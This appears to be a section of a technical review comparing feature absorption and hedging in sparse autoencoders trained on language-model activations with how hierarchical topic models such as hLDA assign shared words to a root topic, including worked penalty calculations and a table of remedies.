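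Forcing a link between parent and child latents doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE trained on activations from image models. In the H-SAE, children were hardly ever more specific than their parents. Matryoshka SAEs had less of the usual absorption, but they still showed a softer form, as did standard TopK and hierarchical SAEs. In this form, the parent still fires, but more weakly as its child becomes stronger, which resembles the partial absorption in the toy models. The Matryoshka version with nested groups of latents, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, mostly learned abstract features with no clear order between general and specific. Hedging in the inner groups could explain this, though Grandien and colleagues didn't test for it.

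For most of the designs, Grandien and colleagues had to infer the hierarchy from how often latents fired together, which can be misleading. In an example from *Tree SAE*, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like the child of a latent for time words such as "today" and "weekdays", because the time latent also fired very weakly on the party names. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires both latents' decoder directions to match the child's concept.

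In the Tree SAE, a child latent can fire only if its assigned parent does, and training periodically moves inactive children to other parents. Each layer of the tree, together with the layers above it, must also reconstruct the input. On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE's absorption and splitting scores were about as good as those of Matryoshka SAEs and better than those of TopK SAEs. With only about 6,000 latents, it did better than Matryoshka. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, did worse than TopK on both measures. A drawback of the strict tree is that many of its latents never fire.

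The main experiments on the H-SAE and the Tree SAE test for absorption but not for hedging. Both designs require the general latents to reconstruct the input without their children, as Matryoshka SAEs do, which probably puts some pressure on those latents to hedge. The H-SAE gives this requirement a weight of only 0.1, while the Tree SAE weights all its layers equally. By the reasoning in *Feature Hedging*, the Tree SAE's parent latents should hedge more, unless its larger number of general latents offsets this. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) could be used to check, because its synthetic data contains both correlated and hierarchical features and the true features are known.

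## Topic trees and sparse autoencoders compared

Feature absorption moves a general direction into a specific latent. An hLDA tree does nearly the reverse, because its root topic takes general words out of the specific topics. The trees are therefore a good precedent for absorption only if the same mechanism explains both results.

### Published links between the two models

Researchers connected learned dictionaries with topic trees well before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) studied a method that represents a signal as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary, as an SAE's decoder does. They arranged the directions in a tree whose shape they fixed in advance, and a direction could be active only if all its ancestors were. The method learned hierarchies of topics from text, and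 the researchers describe it as a bridge to hLDA. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) shows a tree of 13 topics learned with this method and describes hLDA as a probabilistic way to learn similar trees.

Girrbach and Akata connect topic models to SAEs. In their version of LDA, a document is an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text), which is the sum of many small contributions, each with a topic, a direction and a strength. Under certain assumptions, the most probable explanation of an embedding minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength, which is the basic SAE loss. One assumption is that the strengths of different topics are independent, which is false when one feature always implies another. They leave the extension to hierarchical topic models for future work.

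Other researchers build topic models from SAE latents. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) does this with latents of document embeddings. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, run LDA on counts of latents instead of words, counting a latent once for each token on which it fires strongly. Absorption would distort these counts, because a document that repeats "short" would add to the count of the "short" latent but not the "starts with S" latent.

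None of these works appears to compare feature absorption with the way a topic tree divides shared words. The comparison below is therefore not an established view in either field, and its calculations are unpublished.

### Side by side

| | Topic tree (hLDA) | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Topic, a distribution over words | Latent, with an encoder and a decoder direction |
| Data point | A document, made up of separate word occurrences | The activation for one token |
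| How contributions combine | Each occurrence goes to one topic, and the topics' shares add up over the document | Several latents can fire on the same activation, and their directions add up |
| Penalty for storing the shared part in several units | Yes, from a small topic-word prior | None |
| Penalty for using a second unit on a data point | Depends on the level prior, which can also reward it | Always, through the penalty or the limit on firing |
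| Unit that usually gets the shared part | The root | The specific latent |

Topic trees and SAEs are most alike in that the data don't determine a single solution. The fraction ε of the root topic in a child topic can vary within limits without changing the fit, and so can the fraction δ of the general direction in an SAE's specific latent. In both cases, the solution chosen from those that fit equally well depends on a preference for more economical ones.

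Similar evidence would settle the choice in both models. In a topic model, a document with no root words would determine the child topic, but function words make such documents very rare. In an SAE, an input with the specific feature but not the general one would show what the specific feature looks like alone, but a strict hierarchy of features rules out such inputs by definition. Even when Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occasionally occur alone, some absorption remained. An SAE trades reconstruction error against its sparsity penalty, so a few such inputs aren't decisive.

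Zhang and colleagues discuss archetypal SAEs, in which each decoder direction must be a weighted average of training inputs. If every input with the specific feature also has the general one, every such average contains at least as much of the general feature as of the specific one, unless the SAE first subtracts a constant from its inputs. The specific latent then has to include the general direction. Similarly, if every child topic in a tree had to be an average of real documents, each would include the word "the".

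### Storing a word and using a topic

The basic SAE penalty on summed strengths has no direct counterpart in a topic tree. A document's level weights always add up to one, so a penalty on their sum would be the same for every division. Merging topics doesn't reduce the word count either. If 50 words from the root and 50 from a child move to a child that includes both vocabularies, the document still has 100 words. In the toy SAE, by contrast, merging lowered the summed strength from 2 to 1.41.

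Girrbach and Akata's derivation is consistent with this. The penalty comes from their prior on the total strength of an embedding, while all mixtures of topics are equally likely. A preference for few topics requires a Dirichlet parameter below one. Their model also has no prior on the directions, so nothing in it corresponds to hLDA's topic-word prior.

The sparsity penalty, which favors few active units, can produce absorption on its own. Chanin and colleagues give a proof, and the online post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* sketches one for a simplified SAE with separate encoder and decoder directions. If the preference for few active units causes absorption, a topic tree with a similar preference should also move shared words into the specific topics. This happened in the two-branch tree under a level prior of α = 0.1, where the state with an empty root was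 best.

That result came from two branches and 20 documents. The score has a part for the documents and a part for the topics, which grow differently. In the earlier example of a 100-word document, half shared words and half specific to its subject, using both the root and a child gains 69.3 nats, as a common topic did in the flat model. But the level prior makes an even split between the two levels less probable than using only one.

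| Level prior | Loss from using two levels | Net effect of using the root, per document |
|---|---|---|
| α = 50 | 26.3 | +43.0 |
| α = 1 | 66.8 | +2.5 |
| α = 0.1 | 71.9 | −2.6 |

These amounts add up over the documents, while the topics' part of the score depends mainly on the number of branches. The next table shows which state scores higher, and by how many nats, when each branch has its own subject word. The vocabulary is still 1,000 terms and η is still 0.01.

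| | 2 branches, 20 documents | 10 branches, 20 documents | 10 branches, 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics' part of the score | Copies by 29 | Root by 106 | Root by 107 |
| Documents' part, α = 0.1 | Copies by 52 | Copies by 52 | Copies by 262 |
| Total, α = 0.1 | Copies by 81 | Root by 54 | Copies by 155 |
| Total, α = 1 | Root by 22 | Root by 157 | Root by 360 |

With two branches, the topics' part favours copies because an empty root leaves one topic fewer to learn. With ten branches, the penalty for ten copies outweighs that advantage. This penalty hardly changes when the number of documents rises from 20 to 100, so in a large collection the documents' part determines whether the root or the copies are favoured. In a topic tree, that depends on the level prior. An SAE is penalised for each additional active latent but not for storing copies, and it trains on millions of inputs,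 so the general direction tends to move into the specific latents.

A topic tree could also show absorption. Suppose the collection has 100 documents and α = 0.1, and all branches but one take their shared words from the root. If the remaining branch makes its own copies of "the" and "model", it incurs a penalty of about 18 nats but gains 2.6 nats per document. It would therefore keep its own copies if it had about seven documents or more, and use the root otherwise. A reader who found "the" and "model" at the root might assume that every document uses that topic, although documents in a branch with its own copies don't. The "starts with S" latent is misleading in the same way.

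No published tree described so far was deliberately given a level prior that would cause this. In this example, the level prior in the journal runs of hLDA favoured the root by the equivalent of 43 nats per document.

### What the root resembles

Zhang and colleagues separate three questions that researchers have discussed as absorption: whether the dictionary contains a direction for the general concept, whether a specific latent fires on a given input, and whether a latent skips some members of its concept. The first-letter test measures the last of these. An hLDA tree has a general topic, and in the printed maximum-flow abstract more than two thirds of the words are assigned to it, so there is no sign of the skipping that defines absorption in SAEs.

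The root looks more like a hedged latent when it also includes specific words. In the maximum-flow abstract, "path" was assigned to the root, although "paths" was at the middle level. The cause differs, however, because hedging results from a shortage of latents, whereas the tree had a suitable topic for "path".

Zhang and colleagues' shared direction is another partial match. It replaces specific latents only when several of them would fire on the same input. An hLDA document uses only one topic at each level, so their formula can't explain why function words go to the root. The outcomes are similar, but the root reduces duplication across documents, while the shared latent reduces the number of latents that fire on a single input.

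Flat LDA is a better test of the parallel. With even priors, each topic for the patent abstracts included "the", which resembles feature splitting. The uneven topic prior of Wallach and colleagues lowered the penalty for using an additional topic, and the function words gathered in that topic. Changing this penalty was thus enough to move the shared words. This is the best evidence from real text that the two models share a mechanism, although the uneven prior was fitted to the data and affected how the sampler searched.

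Repeated words, such as "game" in the *New York Times* tree, look like partial absorption but are weaker evidence, because a topic model has to repeat any word that one branch uses unusually often, whatever the prior. In the toy SAE, by contrast, absorption occurred even though the general feature was equally strong with and without the specific one.

### Which remedies carry over

| Remedy in topic models | Closest counterpart in SAEs | Expected effect on absorption |
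|---|---|---|
| Fixed background distribution | The constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction | None for features that occur in only some inputs |
| Uneven topic prior | A smaller penalty on general latents | Weaker, but only complete exemption removes it |
| Rule that a topic requires its ancestors | A tree-structured penalty or a built-in tree | Removes most of the saving, but needs a tree |
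| Separate prediction of the document at each level | Nested reconstruction, as in Matryoshka SAEs | Less absorption, probably more hedging |
| Labels for documents | Labels for tokens, as in the first-letter test | Makes it measurable but doesn't prevent it |
| Stop-word list | Filtering out latents after training | None |

**Background.** The constant in an SAE's decoder is the counterpart of a background distribution. It is added to every reconstruction without penalty, so it can represent whatever all activations share. But "starts with S" applies to only a fraction of tokens, so a constant can't represent it. Girrbach and Akata use a word background when they translate latents into topics. It accounts for 30 per cent of each word's predicted probability, and they also give less weight to words that occur in many documents. Both steps improve the word lists without changing which latents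 fire.

**Uneven penalties.** An SAE could copy the uneven prior by multiplying the penalty on general latents by a factor g below one. For the input with both features, with decoder directions of length 1, the penalty is then

g · (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

and it is lowest at δ = g / √(1 − g²), up to a maximum of 1. Absorption is complete if g is above about 0.71. At g = 0.5, the specific latent still contains 0.58 of the general direction for each unit of its own, and at g = 0.1 it contains 0.10. Absorption therefore shrinks gradually and reaches zero only when general latents are free to fire. Training would also need a way to identify the general latents. Wallach and colleagues let the sampler favour the topics that documents used most, and firing frequency could serve the same purpose in an SAE. None of the SAE experiments described earlier tests this.

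The tree-structured penalty of Jenatton and colleagues addresses absorption more directly. It groups each direction with all its descendants and penalizes each group that has at least one active member. In the toy example, when an input has both features and both latents fire, two groups are active, the general latent's and the specific latent's. If only the specific latent fires, both groups are still active, because the specific latent also belongs to the general latent's group. The penalty is 2 in both cases, so silencing the general latent does not reduce it.

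In practice they replace this count with a smoother function, the weighted sum of a norm over each group. If all the weights are 1 and the norm is the largest strength in the group, the sum is 2 for separate latents and 2.83 for complete absorption. With the Euclidean norm, the sums are 2.41 and 2.83, but partial absorption with δ of about 0.3 gives only 2.30. The choice of norm therefore affects whether some absorption remains. The method also requires specifying the shape of the tree before training, which nobody knows for a language model with tens of thousands of features. The Tree SAE deals with this by moving inactive latents to new parents during training.

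Each level of TraCo predicts the document separately. A Matryoshka SAE instead nests its groups of latents, so the larger groups include the general latents and the specific latents only have to add what is missing. Nesting is better suited to separating general from specific features, although the inner groups can hedge by mixing correlated features into one latent. A comment on Karvonen and colleagues' post announcing SAEBench raises a similar objection, that the design assumes a narrow SAE reconstructs general features perfectly. No topic model described here uses nested reconstruction.

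Labels don't determine how either model divides shared content between general and specific topics or latents, but a researcher with enough labels can train a linear probe and use it in place of the general latent. This solves the problem for known features. However, the main reason to train an SAE is to find features that have no labels.

**Stop-word lists.** Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues use a language model to filter out latents that are irrelevant to a document's subject, such as those for low-level grammar, before they fit their topics. This is close to using a stop-word list and seems reasonable for topic modelling. It doesn't help with absorption, because the general feature, such as "starts with S", is usually what the researcher wants to keep.

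No topic-model remedy corresponds to tying the encoder to the decoder. The Gibbs sampler for hLDA uses the same word distributions to generate words and to assign them to topics, so there is no separate encoder that could learn exceptions.

### How far to rely on the precedent

The case for using topic models as a precedent is that different divisions of the vocabulary can fit the documents equally well. Better sampling or more documents don't necessarily recover the intended division, because it may not be the most probable one under the model. In the calculation with ten branches, adding documents moved the result away from the shared root. SAE researchers should therefore not expect longer training to remove absorption. Measures can also mislead in both fields, since coherence scores can favour stop words and a low absorption rate can favour an SAE with no proper general latent.

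Topic modellers also openly choose a division to suit its use. Blei and colleagues advise readers who want to explore a collection to try several settings and look for a useful tree, and those who want good predictions to fit the settings to the data. SAE researchers could likewise choose a design according to whether the latents must work as reliable classifiers or only give a compact description.

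There are two serious objections to the parallel. The first is that hLDA trees would lead us to expect a general SAE latent to gather the shared part and the specific latents to lose it, but the first-letter experiments found the opposite. The parallel gives the right prediction only once we account for the different penalties, and the proofs about SAEs already give that prediction without topic models.

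The other objection is that a word occurrence in an abstract has no true topic, whereas a language model performs a computation that researchers can interfere with, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" latent. They also warn that absorption makes it harder to describe such a computation as a circuit of a few latents. A badly divided topic tree has no similar consequence, and its readers can check every topic's vocabulary for missing words.

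Despite these objections, the comparison supports a general expectation that the penalties will determine where a shared part goes if the data don't. It gives little support for predictions about a particular SAE, because the outcome depends on penalties that topic trees don't have. Even the calculated reversal is weaker evidence than a real test, which would fit hLDA to the same abstracts under a prior that favours a single level and check whether the larger branches stop using the root.
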